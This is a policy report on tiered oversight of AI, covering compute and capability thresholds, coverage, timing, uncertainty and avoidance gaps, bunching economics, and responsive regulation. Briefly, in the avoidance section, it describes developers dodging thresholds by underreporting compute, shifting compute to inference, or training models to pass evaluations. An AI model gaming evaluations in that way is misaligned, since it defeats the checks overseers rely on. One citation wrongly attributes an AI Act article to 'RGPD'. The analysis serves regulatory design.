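# Scaling AI oversight with capability: tiers, thresholds and the gaps between them

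## What tiered oversight is and how gaps arise

Tiered oversight sorts AI systems, or the companies that build them, into classes and places stricter duties on the higher classes. The European Union has written it into law, and many leading AI developers apply a version of it to their own models. Other fields have used the method for decades. For example, large banks face closer supervision than small ones, and a factory may need a permit once its emissions pass a certain tonnage.

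Danger rises gradually, while duties usually rise in steps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, observes that most risks vary continuously whereas thresholds set discrete boundaries. The AI company Anthropic met the same problem with its own rules. The change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

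In a hypothetical example, capability runs from 0 to 10, and the units of oversight a system needs equal its capability score. A law with two tiers gives 2 units to systems below capability 5 and 8 units to the rest. A system at 4.9 then gets 2 units when it needs 4.9, and a system at 5.1 gets 8 when it needs 5.1. The shortfall is largest just below the threshold, and the excess is largest just above it. More tiers would shrink both errors, but each one adds a threshold that somebody has to measure and defend.

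### The terms

Oversight intensity means how much testing, reporting, outside inspection and security a system is subject to, and how much power anyone has to stop it. These components can vary independently. A developer might file long reports to a regulator that cannot halt a release, for example, so "strict" and "light" are only rough summaries.

A tier is a class of systems or firms that all carry the same duties. A threshold is the value of a measured quantity at which a system or firm moves from one tier to the next. Since nobody can measure the risk of an AI model directly, most rules rely on a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for risk. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A threshold set in FLOP is called a compute threshold. A capability threshold depends instead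 on what a model can do, such as give real help with a biological weapon.

Lawmakers care about risk, but compute measures it only indirectly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions with nested proxies tend to drift from their purpose. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that developers can measure training compute reliably, although it may track risk poorly, while statistics on a model's use after release can track risk well but are hard to collect. Bommasani and colleagues add that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, but test results exist only once there is a model to test, and the number of users is unknown until after release. In general, measures closer to actual harm become available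 later.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). The provider must then test the model against deliberate attack, assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU, and report incidents (RGPD, *Article 55*). The Commission can also place a model in this upper tier on other grounds, and it describes the 10^25 figure as under review (European Commission, *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*).

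In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards for models that reached certain thresholds of dangerous capability. It called the numbered sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The company switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025, according to its post on the policy's third version (Anthropic, 2026). It now uses the levels only to describe protections already in place. For more capable future models, it prefers to ask what argument a developer should make about risk, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023.

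### Why lawmakers and companies use tiers

Even where risk is continuous, regulators use tiers instead of a sliding scale mostly for practical reasons. The plainest is that inspectors are scarce. *Criterion 3. Risk focus and proportionality*, part of a toolkit for inspection agencies from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), says that inspectors cannot effectively cover everyone and that agencies which pretend otherwise end up choosing arbitrarily. A threshold lets an agency make the choice openly. For example, the Federal Reserve applies heightened scrutiny to American banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

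A developer that cannot tell whether a rule covers its model may spend money complying with requirements that don't apply to it, or may break the rule by accident. A fixed threshold in FLOP removes most of that doubt before the training run begins.

Tiers also reduce the burden on small developers. Economists have long studied this use. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, defined tiering as putting lighter requirements on smaller firms. The case for it is weaker in AI than in most industries, because a small firm can build a powerful model. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example and advise against thresholds based on generic measures of company size. A headcount threshold could class OpenAI and Anthropic as modest businesses, while a large established company that was only experimenting with AI would fall into the upper tier.

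Besides saving effort, tiers make a company decide in advance which level of risk is unacceptable and what it will do on reaching it, as Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Tiers*. This is useful when those making the decision later will have a product ready to sell.

### Four ways a system ends up under-governed

Any stepped rule gives systems just below a threshold somewhat less oversight than their risk warrants, even if it measures risk perfectly, and lawmakers may accept this to keep the rule simple. Gaps are more troubling when a system gets less oversight than the rule's makers intended. These gaps fall into four groups: coverage gaps, timing gaps, uncertainty gaps and avoidance. The grouping and labels are this report's own, but other writers have described each problem.

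A law might set a single compute threshold. Any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to go through outside testing, and its developer would have to protect it against theft. Developers of models below the threshold would only have to publish a two-page summary.

A coverage gap exists when the proxy places a system below the threshold even though it is as dangerous as systems above it. Suppose that, under the imaginary law, a small laboratory trains a biology model on carefully chosen data with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold. The model gives as much help with a pathogen as the large general models do, but the laboratory only has to publish two pages.

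Technical progress widens this gap every year that the threshold stays fixed. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At the slow end, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years; at the fast end, it would take about 2.8 × 10^22. Even the slow end would quickly make a fixed threshold obsolete. *Legal Considerations* describes a similar problem in the 1990s, when the United States restricted supercomputer exports based on the machines' theoretical speed. Ordinary computers kept overtaking the limit, officials kept raising it, and eventually the measure stopped making sense, which left the controls "ineffective at best" for several years. The export limit had to rise to avoid burdening ordinary trade, whereas an AI threshold would have to fall.

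*Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the computing power that harmful campaigns would need with the needs of ordinary work such as spam detection, call-centre transcription and protein structure prediction. The two overlap so much that a compute threshold low enough to block the harmful uses would disrupt many legitimate ones. On that evidence, changing the threshold cannot close the coverage gap by itself, and the rule would need another measure alongside compute.

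In a timing gap, a system has crossed the threshold but the stricter oversight is not yet working. Suppose a training run passes 10^26 FLOP in March, but the outside testers are booked until July and the equipment to protect the model from theft arrives in August. Everyone agrees which tier the model belongs to, but for five months it has only the protection of the tier below. Capability thresholds involve some delay because a developer can only run the decisive tests on a model that already exists.

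A company can also handle the delay by withholding the model until the safeguards are ready. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace. However, pausing general release does not determine what a company does with a model internally.

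An uncertainty gap arises when nobody can tell whether the system has crossed the threshold. Suppose the imaginary law also had a capability threshold, which applied its full duties to any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure. The developer runs a trial in which 5 of the 20 volunteers with the model's help succeed, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. These results are consistent both with a model that gives no help and with one that triples the success rate.

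Larger trials would narrow the range, but they take time. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests and the slower laboratory studies finish only after more powerful models are available. Better results would still leave some doubt, because these tests give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. As Caputo and colleagues note, they show what a model did under test, not everything it could do. When the results are uncertain, the model's tier therefore depends on the burden of proof. The model stays in the lower tier if the stricter duties apply only once somebody has shown that it crossed the line, but it moves up if the developer has to show that it is below the line. Anthropic says it has taken the cautious course in such cases and applied the safeguards.

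Avoidance means keeping or reporting the measured quantity just below a threshold to escape the duties above it. Suppose a developer under the imaginary law plans a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, works out what the testing would cost, and stops at 9.7 × 10^25 instead. It recovers the lost performance by having the finished model use more compute per answer, which the law does not count. Another developer trains past the threshold and leaves some of the compute out of its reported total.

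Economists call a threshold a notch if the total burden jumps there, even for those who barely cross it. Bunching is the excess of firms or products that then appears just below the threshold, and it is the statistical sign that people are responding to the rule. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that fixed thresholds encourage this behaviour in AI as they did in banking, and proposes thresholds that move. Basing thresholds on capability instead of compute does not remove the incentive, since companies could train their models to pass the evaluations, a risk that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) raises.

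Avoidance and a coverage gap can look identical from outside, because in both cases a powerful model falls below the threshold, but they need different remedies. Lowering the threshold will cover the biology laboratory, at least for a while, but the developer that stopped at 9.7 × 10^25 may respond by stopping sooner.

### Capability and conduct are separate questions

Discussions of "risk-based" oversight often merge the question of how much oversight a given level of capability calls for with the question of how a regulator should treat a developer that behaves well or badly.

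The OECD toolkit treats risk and conduct separately. Under its criterion on risk, the frequency of inspections should be proportional to risk, defined as the likelihood of an adverse event combined with the severity of its consequences. The toolkit stresses that high risk is very different from a high likelihood of violation. Conduct is covered in *Criterion 4. Responsive regulation*. Responsive regulation is the theory that a regulator should start with persuasion and escalate or relax depending on how the firm behaves. Its best-known device is the enforcement pyramid, which orders sanctions from persuasion, used often, at the base to loss of licence, used rarely, at the top.

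A regulator that could only adjust overall strictness would mishandle some companies, because dangerous models and careless companies need different responses. Suppose a careful company has a model that could help design a pathogen, while a careless one has a model that writes advertising copy and always files its paperwork late. The first company's model needs far more testing and security than the second's, while the second company needs warnings and, if those fail, fines.

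The two questions are related. The OECD lists a firm's track record among the factors that should decide whom to inspect, which is reasonable because careless firms have more accidents. But a clean record doesn't limit the damage if someone steals the model. People disagree about how much a developer's good conduct should lighten oversight of a very capable system, and this disagreement is easy to miss when one word covers both questions.

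### What different kinds of evidence can show

Economic and regulatory theory can predict which way developers will move when a rule's requirements jump at a threshold, and under what assumptions, but seldom how far. Field trials, surveys and enforcement records provide evidence mainly about conduct. Trials can test whether inspection and escalating sanctions change what firms do, while surveys and enforcement records show how regulators act in practice, which often differs from how they should act in theory.

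The best numbers on avoidance come from financial and environmental rules, where thousands of firms or plants sit near a threshold and bunching is visible in the data. Only about a dozen AI companies publish safety frameworks, so a gap in the distribution of models below 10^25 FLOP could easily be chance. Any lesson about avoidance in AI therefore has to be drawn by analogy from industries where the measured quantity changes much more slowly. Case reports can show how a gap in oversight opened and who noticed it, but not how often this happens. The AI thresholds themselves provide the most direct evidence, but that record begins only in 2023, and both the rules and the models have changed several times since.

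## Economic theory: how a step in the rules changes behaviour

Economists developed the theory of thresholds mainly by studying taxes, where the burden is a sum of money and the authorities hold millions of returns. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a guide to measuring how people respond to thresholds, distinguishes notches, where the total burden jumps, from kinks, where the total does not jump but each further unit adds more to it than before.

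Income tax brackets are kinks, because somebody who earns one dollar over a bracket limit pays the higher rate on that dollar only. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, estimates that at least half of the undergraduates who start a public finance class mistake the kinks in the American income tax for notches.

The Saver's Credit, an American tax credit for retirement saving, also created a real notch. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim back half of a $2,000 deposit, while a couple with $30,001 could claim only a fifth, so the extra dollar of income cost the second couple $600. Tiered AI rules mostly create notches as well, because a model barely over a compute threshold is subject to all the upper-tier duties.

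### A worked example

Suppose a developer builds a model of capability q, and would choose capability a if there were no rules. The developer's gain is aq − q²/2, which rises until q reaches a and then falls, because further capability costs more than it earns.

A law now imposes duties that cost C on any model above a threshold T. A developer with a above T has two sensible choices. It can build at a and bear the duties, which leaves it a²/2 − C, or stop at T, which leaves it aT − T²/2. Leaving C aside, stopping at T makes it worse off by (a − T)²/2, so it stops there if this loss is less than C.

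With T = 100 and C = 50, every developer that wanted to build between 100 and 110 builds at exactly 100, while one that wanted to build at 111 does so and bears the duties. The distribution of models therefore has a spike at the threshold and a gap between 100 and 110, which Slemrod calls a "hole".

The retreat is large compared with the cost that causes it. A developer that wanted a capability of 110 would gain 6,050 without the rule. The duties would take less than 1% of that gain, yet they are enough to make the developer give up 9% of its capability. This happens because giving up the first few units barely reduces the gain. A developer that wanted 101 loses only 0.5 by stopping at 100 and saves the 50 that the duties would take.

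Suppose lawmakers split the duties into two steps, with a cost of 25 at 100 and another 25 at 120. Each step now leads developers to hold back if they wanted to exceed its threshold by up to about 7. The largest reduction in capability falls from 10 to 7, but more developers hold back because the affected ranges add up to about 14 instead of 10. If developers' preferences are spread evenly, the total capability given up does not change.

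A charge of 5 for each unit above 100 creates a kink. Developers that wanted between 100 and 105 still stop at 100, and those that wanted more build 5 less than they would have. To remove the bunching altogether, the charge has to start from almost nothing and rise gradually, as a charge of (q − 100)²/8 does. Each developer that wanted more than 100 then goes four-fifths of the way from 100 to the level it wanted, so none of them stops at 100. The reduction is larger for developers that wanted more, and one that wanted 200 builds at 180.

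| Rule | Developer wanted 104 | Developer wanted 112 | Developer wanted 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 50 at 100 | builds 100, bears 0 | builds 112, bears 50 | builds 125, bears 50 |
| Steps of 25 at 100 and 120 | builds 100, bears 0 | builds 112, bears 25 | builds 120, bears 25 |
| 5 per unit above 100 | builds 100, bears 0 | builds 107, bears 35 | builds 120, bears 100 |
| (q − 100)²/8 above 100 | builds 103.2, bears 1.3 | builds 109.6, bears 11.5 | builds 120, bears 50 |

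The smooth rule in the last row changes what every developer above the line builds, but it produces no spike in the statistics. An absence of bunching is evidence that nobody is dodging a step, but the rule may still have an effect.

### How economists measure bunching

Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) explain in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* that the method needs only anonymous counts of tax returns at each income level. The researcher sets aside the region around the threshold, draws a smooth curve through the rest of the distribution, and uses the curve to estimate what people would have done without the threshold. The bunching is the excess over the curve just below the threshold.

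A researcher can then estimate the burden from the size of the excess. Suppose that in the worked example ten developers want each unit of capability, and a researcher who does not know C finds 100 more models than expected at the threshold. Those 100 must have come from a range 10 units wide, so C is 10²/2, or 50. This estimate depends on the smooth curve being right and on the researcher knowing how quickly a developer's gain falls as it settles for less capability than it wants.

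With a notch, it is also difficult to decide where the hole ends. Slemrod describes how two economists, Kleven and Waseem, chose the end point so that the number of people missing from the hole equalled the number in the spike. They also used the hole to work out how many people were unable to respond. Just above a notch in Pakistan's income tax, a person could work less and take home more, so nobody should have stayed there. Many wage earners did, presumably because employees can rarely adjust their salaries by a small amount. The self-employed moved below the line more readily. Bunching over a short period can therefore understate how far people would move if they had time to rearrange their affairs.

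### Whether stopping at the line lowers risk

Whether a retreat to the threshold makes anyone safer depends on what the threshold measures.

If q in the worked example is the danger itself, a developer that stops at 100 instead of 110 has built a less dangerous model. But if q is only a proxy, the developer can hold it at 100 and recover the capability by other means, as the imaginary developer that stopped at 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP did. The model is then as dangerous as it would have been at 110, but the upper tier's duties don't apply to it, so the threshold's effect is worse than it appears from the figures.

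Tax authorities have long had the same trouble with their own proxies, which Slemrod calls "surrogate" tax bases. For example, the United States taxes a rise in the value of shares when the owner sells them. When the top rate was due to go from 20% to 28% in 1987, owners rushed to sell at the end of 1986. This changed when they sold, but not necessarily how much they saved or spent. Slemrod has proposed that people change the timing of transactions most readily, then their accounting, and lastly real decisions such as how much to work. If developers behave similarly, a proxy they can shift by relabelling or rescheduling will change a lot, but the change will mean little for safety.

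Firms also redesign products to fit a definition. Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, and a three-wheeled motorcycle appeared with benches for up to eight passengers. After Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats soon went on sale. *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (2017) works out where to draw such lines. According to Slemrod, who helped develop the theory, one answer is to put the line so close to the lightly taxed product that nobody gains by inventing something in between. Such a line is easier to draw between motorcycles and cars than between AI models, which have no obvious break between the ordinary and the dangerous.

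### The French 50-employee rule

Among other duties, a French firm that reaches 50 employees must create a works council and a health and safety committee and report detailed information on its staff to the Labour Ministry. The number of firms drops sharply between 49 and 50 employees in France but not in the United States.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used this pattern to estimate the rule's cost by fitting an economic model to data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. In the model, abler managers run larger firms, and without the rule the number of firms would fall steadily with size along a power-law curve. In the data, firms pile up just below 50 workers and are scarce just above, and the whole curve is lower for larger firms. They took the lower curve as a sign that the duties add to the cost of every worker,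 rather than imposing a one-off cost.

They estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour and reduced GDP by 3.4%, mostly through unemployment, because French wages do not fall enough to offset the extra cost. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3%. Workers lost most, while small firms gained because they could hire at lower wages without bearing the duties. The model treats the duties purely as a cost, so the estimate leaves out any benefit to staff, such as safer workplaces.

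Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, studied the same rule and estimated a much smaller cost. They found the rule equivalent to a one-off cost of about a year's average salary plus a payroll tax of only 0.04%, and estimated that removing it would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%. Their model also fits the break at 50 well. The two studies measure somewhat different losses, but the gap between their estimates is still worryingly wide. The break in the distribution is clear, but estimates of its cost depend heavily on the model used to explain it.

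The firms may also have changed their behaviour less than their declared sizes suggest. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) finds the peak at 49 in the sizes that employers declare in tax documents, but not in sizes reconstructed from individual workers' social security records. It concludes that a large proportion of employers manipulate the number they declare. Garicano and colleagues had considered evasion and reported that their results held despite it, but an estimate that relies on the shape of the declared distribution is weaker if much of that shape comes from misreporting.

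The most useful part of this dispute for AI is the method. Telling real shrinkage from relabelling required a second measurement that the employers did not control. A regulator that saw several models reported just under a compute threshold would need a similar independent record, such as the billing records of the company that rented out the chips. The same caution applies to the bunching that researchers have found in banking and under pollution rules.

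### Who should be exempt

Exempting small firms may be worthwhile even if avoidance is common. Brock and Evans showed that, when compliance has economies of scale, a tiered rule can be better than a uniform one for some people and worse for nobody. For example, an outside audit might cost $2 million whether the developer earns $5 million a year or $5 billion. The smaller developer may have to close, and if its activities do little harm, society gains little in return.

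That result requires the regulator to know a good deal about each firm. In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, Kaplow (2017) instead assumed that the regulator can see how much a firm produces but not how efficient it is. Every unit of output causes harm, but less if the firm is regulated. Regulated firms pay a fixed cost plus a cost per unit. When the regulator exempts firms below a certain output, the most efficient firms stay above the threshold, the least efficient are below it anyway, and those in the middle produce exactly the threshold amount.

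Kaplow found that the clustering is sometimes good for society. Suppose a regulated firm makes 150 units, each causing harm of 2, for a total harm of 300. If it shrinks to an exemption limit of 100 units, it drops its precautions and the harm per unit rises. If the harm per unit rises to 2.5, total harm falls to 250. If it rises to 4, total harm rises to 400. The firm's incentive to shrink may be too weak in the first case and is too strong in the second.

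Kaplow shows that higher compliance costs need not justify a more generous exemption. If a firm is indifferent between shrinking to qualify for the exemption and complying, the compliance costs it would save by shrinking equal the profit it would lose. These cancel out, leaving only the change in harm. The best exemption can therefore be zero, however expensive compliance is.

This complicates the rule that a real reduction in capability lowers risk. A model at capability 110 with outside testing and strong protection against theft could be safer than a model at 100 with neither. Bunching statistics show only how far developers retreat to avoid the duties, but to judge a threshold, a regulator also has to know how much the duties reduce danger.

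### Steps or slopes

The legal scholar Adam Kolber has made a general case against sharp thresholds, first in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014). *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) compares a smooth law to a dimmer and a bumpy one to a light switch. A flat $100 fine for speeding is bumpy, while a fine of $10 for each mile per hour over the limit is much smoother. Arkansas can add ten years to the sentence of somebody who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school and nothing for somebody who sells them a foot further away, although their guilt is practically the same. Kolber calls this mismatch "rounding error". He argues that crossing a legal line need not have such dramatic effects, even if the law may have to draw one somewhere.

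Misplacing the line also matters less under a smooth rule, as Kolber (2021) argues in *Line Drawing in the Dark*. Suppose lawmakers set a speed limit 2 miles per hour too high. With the graduated fine, no driver underpays by more than $20. With the flat fine, drivers whose speed falls between the correct limit and the actual one escape the full $100, and everyone else pays the right amount. The smooth rule spreads the error over many people instead of concentrating it on a few. That is an advantage for AI thresholds, because nobody can say with confidence where they should be.

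Stepped incentives can also waste effort. American and Canadian schemes to encourage fuel-efficient cars changed the tax or subsidy in jumps, so a tiny improvement gained a carmaker a lot if the car was just short of a step and nothing if it was far from one. Slemrod and a colleague calculated that the incentive at the steps averaged $4,720 for each extra mile per gallon, compared with the $800 that the environmental benefit justified, and estimated that the improvements cost more than they were worth.

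Steps save inspectors' time, give developers certainty and, as Kolber accepts, can limit officials' discretion. Slemrod adds that a step confines disputes to cases near the line, though people there will contest their cases harder, as students near a grade boundary complain most about their marks. Steps may also attract more attention than gradual changes, but there is little evidence either way.

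The complexity of gradual rules is a weaker objection than it looks. Germany has had continuously rising income tax rates over certain ranges since 2004, and Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, argue that sliding scales are often feasible and often serve the purpose of a tax better. The harder problem is that some duties cannot be applied in part. Slemrod gives the example of value-added tax, where small firms may use simplified rules and a gradual move to the full ones is hard to imagine. In AI oversight, hours of outside testing and the frequency of reports could rise gradually with capability, but a requirement to obtain permission before release either applies or does not.

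### Where the theory breaks down for dangerous AI

In Kaplow's model, harm is proportional to output, so a regulator can add it up across firms, and modest reductions by many firms are worth having. Catastrophic harm may not add up this way. Suppose that in the worked example a model becomes able to guide a novice through making a pathogen at capability 105. The step at 100 stops developers that wanted a capability between 105 and 110, but those that wanted more still build their models, and one such model could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The average reduction in capability is then almost irrelevant, and safety depends on how the duties affect the models above the threshold.

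The case for gradual rules also weakens if danger rises sharply at some level of capability. A developer that wanted to build at 108 would build at 106.4 under the smooth charge, which is past the dangerous point, but would stop at 100 under the single step. A threshold just below the dangerous point is better than a charge that rises gradually across it, but only if somebody knows where that point is and the threshold measures capability directly.

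Charges would work poorly here in any case, because a charge can make a firm bear the harm it causes only if the firm can pay. Kaplow notes that fines and liability have less force against small firms, which often cannot pay, yet regulators often exempt these firms. No AI developer could pay for a sufficiently large disaster. A slope for AI would therefore have to increase oversight rather than a charge.

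The worked example also assumes that a developer can choose q precisely, which is realistic for training compute but not for capability. If capability jumps between one model and the next, a developer aiming for 98 may unintentionally cross the line and end up at 112, while a cautious one may stop well short of it. Both outcomes make the spike harder to see. Jumps also make intermediate tiers less useful. If one model scores 95 and its successor 125, the developer skips the range between the steps at 100 and 120, and both sets of duties fall due at once. The extra tier then gives no additional time to prepare unless its duties begin before the model exists.

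Economists usually assume that a regulator can correct a badly placed threshold after seeing the results. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this kind of revision for AI, including replacing the measure itself if necessary, but they also warn that some harms from powerful AI could be irreversible. A tax authority that sets a threshold in the wrong place loses some revenue and can move the threshold the following year. But if an AI threshold is too high and somebody uses an exempt model to start an epidemic, lowering the threshold will not undo the harm.

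## Responsive regulation: escalating with conduct

The threshold models above treat a developer's decision as a single choice. In practice, a regulator deals with the same firms for years and can change how it treats each one. Responsive regulation is a theory of how it should do so. The theory grew out of a game-theoretic model of inspectors and factories, and regulators in many countries now use some version of it.

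### The enforcement game

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, set out to explain why firms do not exploit inspectors' trust. In each round of the model, a firm chooses to comply or evade and a regulator chooses to be flexible or strict. Neither knows the other's choice until the round is over, and the same two meet again in later rounds. A flexible regulator inspects rarely and overlooks trivial violations, while a strict one enforces every rule.

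Scholz drew on two pollution cases in California. In one, a firm and the local air agency agreed on a production change that cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber would have, and for less money. In the other, the two sides fought in court for years, and the firm eventually installed the smallest legal scrubber and ran it badly. Scholz put the firm's annual cost at about $2 million in the first case and $3 million in the second. Cooperation was better for both sides but risky, because the first firm might have been lying about its emissions, and the agency might have accepted the new process and then demanded the scrubber as well.

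This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The table shows the firm's payoffs, with numbers often used to illustrate the game.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3 | 0 |
| Firm evades | 5 | 1 |

In a single round the firm evades, because evading scores 5 rather than 3 if the regulator is flexible and 1 rather than 0 if it is strict. Over many rounds, the regulator can play tit-for-tat. It starts out flexible, turns strict after any round where the firm evades, and becomes flexible again once the firm complies.

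Tit-for-tat keeps the firm complying only if the firm cares enough about later rounds. Scholz measures this with a discount factor, w, between 0 and 1. It is the probability that there will be another round, multiplied by the value today of a payoff of 1 in that round. A firm that always complies earns 3 + 3w + 3w² + ..., which equals 3/(1 − w). A firm that always evades earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Always complying earns more if w is above 1/2.

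A cleverer firm alternates, evading for one round to earn 5, then complying for one round under strict enforcement and earning 0. Its total is 5/(1 − w²), and steady compliance matches that only if 3(1 + w) is at least 5, so w must be at least 2/3. At w = 0.6, compliance is worth 7.5, constant evasion 6.5 and alternating about 7.8. Scholz built on the work of the political scientist Robert Axelrod, later collected in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), who had proved that if neither constant evasion nor alternating beats compliance, no other strategy does.

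Scholz estimates that when rounds last a year and the next one is certain, an ordinary industrial company has a w (the weight it gives the next round relative to the current one) of about 0.8, which is high enough to sustain cooperation. But if the company sees only an 80% chance that the regulator will still be enforcing the rule next year, w falls to 0.64, and alternating between evasion and compliance becomes the better strategy. Slow detection has the same effect, because if a regulator takes two years to discover an evasion, each round in effect lasts two years. Firms close to bankruptcy also care little about later rounds, and firms that expect the rules to change may stop cooperating before they do.

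AI rules are new and developers may expect them to change, which lowers w. But a developer that brings a new model to the regulator every three months plays short rounds, which raises w. The same company's w would then be about 0.95.

A regulator can also change the payoffs. In another of Scholz's examples, letting cooperative firms meet the rules 10% more cheaply cut the minimum w from 0.67 to 0.23. Fines helped only if firms that behaved well paid less than firms that behaved badly, so adding the same amount to every firm's fine made no difference.

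### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued in *Responsive Regulation* that tit-for-tat suits firms with many different motives, including firms that do not calculate payoffs. Braithwaite, a criminologist, had interviewed executives and watched inspections in industries such as coal mining and nursing homes. Some nursing homes met a minimum standard of care and then maximised profit. Others, often run by churches, gave the best care they could without going broke. Many managers were responsible on some days and greedy on others.

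An inspector rarely knows in advance what motivates a firm's managers. Persuasion costs little and works on managers who want to do the right thing, whereas threats insult them and can unite an industry in resistance. But managers who only want money will exploit a regulator that never punishes. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommended persuasion first, punishment if it fails, and forgiveness once the firm reforms. They cite an official in the American wartime price-control agency, who estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would always try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to the 5% was believable. These figures are only his impression, but they show why the theory needs punishment even if most firms are willing to comply.

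Ayres and Braithwaite's main example of an enforcement pyramid has six rungs:

1. Persuasion: the inspector explains the problem and tries to talk the firm into fixing it.
2. A warning letter.
3. A civil penalty, such as a fine.
4. Criminal prosecution.
5. Temporary suspension of the firm's licence, or closure of the plant.
6. Permanent loss of the licence.

A firm's reasons for complying change as the regulator escalates. Persuasion appeals to the firm's sense of responsibility and penalties appeal to its self-interest, while revoking the licence stops a firm that responds to neither. The steps differ between industries, and Ayres and Braithwaite thought this set would not suit banking.

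They proposed a second pyramid for whole industries. A government first lets the industry regulate itself. If that fails, it moves to enforced self-regulation, then to detailed rules with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and finally to detailed rules with automatic punishment.

### The severe sanction in reserve

Ayres and Braithwaite predicted that regulators with a more severe final sanction would handle more cases through persuasion. They called a regulator with great powers and a gentle manner a "benign big gun". An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies, which Braithwaite co-wrote, had identified a group of agencies that fit this description. The central bank could take over commercial banks and the broadcasting tribunal could revoke licences, but the agencies in this group almost never used such powers. The study could not measure whether they achieved more than other agencies.

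Firms respond to the power they think a regulator has. British water pollution inspectors could threaten only trivial fines, but they kept firms compliant by making prosecution seem both inevitable and humiliating. Such a bluff works until a firm with good lawyers challenges it. A regulator can also reveal its own weakness, as the head of the Australian broadcasting tribunal did in 1987 by publicly calling the tribunal "a toothless tiger".

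A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, rejects the benign big gun as a general theory of regulating social action. It cites research showing that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeds twice as often as armed struggle, and that a violent wing makes a peaceful movement less effective. Armed struggle differs greatly from licensing, so these findings are weak evidence about business regulators, but they undermine the assumption that a harsher peak always helps.

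### Rules that firms write and the state enforces

Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation in 1982. Each firm writes its own rules, and the regulator approves them or sends them back. The firm then polices itself, but if it fails to, the state enforces the firm's rules as it would its own. A contributor to *Regulatory Theory* recalls that the proposal stood out because it gave businesses a significant role while keeping the state central to setting norms, monitoring and enforcement.

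Enforced self-regulation fits AI well, since many leading developers have already written safety frameworks. A framework that the company can rewrite at will is ordinary self-regulation, but it would become enforced self-regulation if a public body had to approve it and could punish breaches. Approval is the weak point, because a company that writes its own thresholds has an incentive to set them high. A regulator can reject them only if it understands the models well enough to know that the thresholds are too high.

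### Capture and outside watchdogs

Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the conditions that encourage cooperation between firms and regulators also encourage capture and corruption. The Australian study found that agencies were more cooperative when they oversaw few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms, and hired many inspectors from the industry. An AI regulator would probably meet most of these conditions, because there are few leading developers and most of the relevant expertise is in the industry.

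They model a captured regulator as one that gives some weight to the firm's payoff and the rest to the public's. Suppose the numbers in the table apply to both sides. If the firm evades while the regulator stays flexible, the public gets 0 and the firm gets 5. If the regulator turns strict, each gets 1. A regulator that gives the firm's payoff more than a fifth of the weight then prefers to stay flexible, so tit-for-tat collapses even if the regulator still cares mostly about the public.

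Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for regulatory capture is tripartism, which adds a public interest group as a third party. The group sees all the information the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations with the firm, and can sue or prosecute if the regulator will not. In workplace safety, the third party might be a trade union. Firms could capture the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to compete for the role. In AI, the regulator's files might describe how to misuse or steal a model, so the group's members would need security vetting.

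*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) collects other scholars' concerns that groups may quarrel over who represents the public, act as a shadow regulator or bring decisions to a halt. The danger of capture can also be overrated. *Regulation and Regulatory Processes* (Coglianese and Kagan, 2007) notes that many consumer, environmental and safety rules impose heavy costs on industry, which would be hard to explain if industry always got its way. But its evidence is mostly about rulemaking, and capture may be easier in enforcement, where fewer people are watching.

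### A floor set by capability

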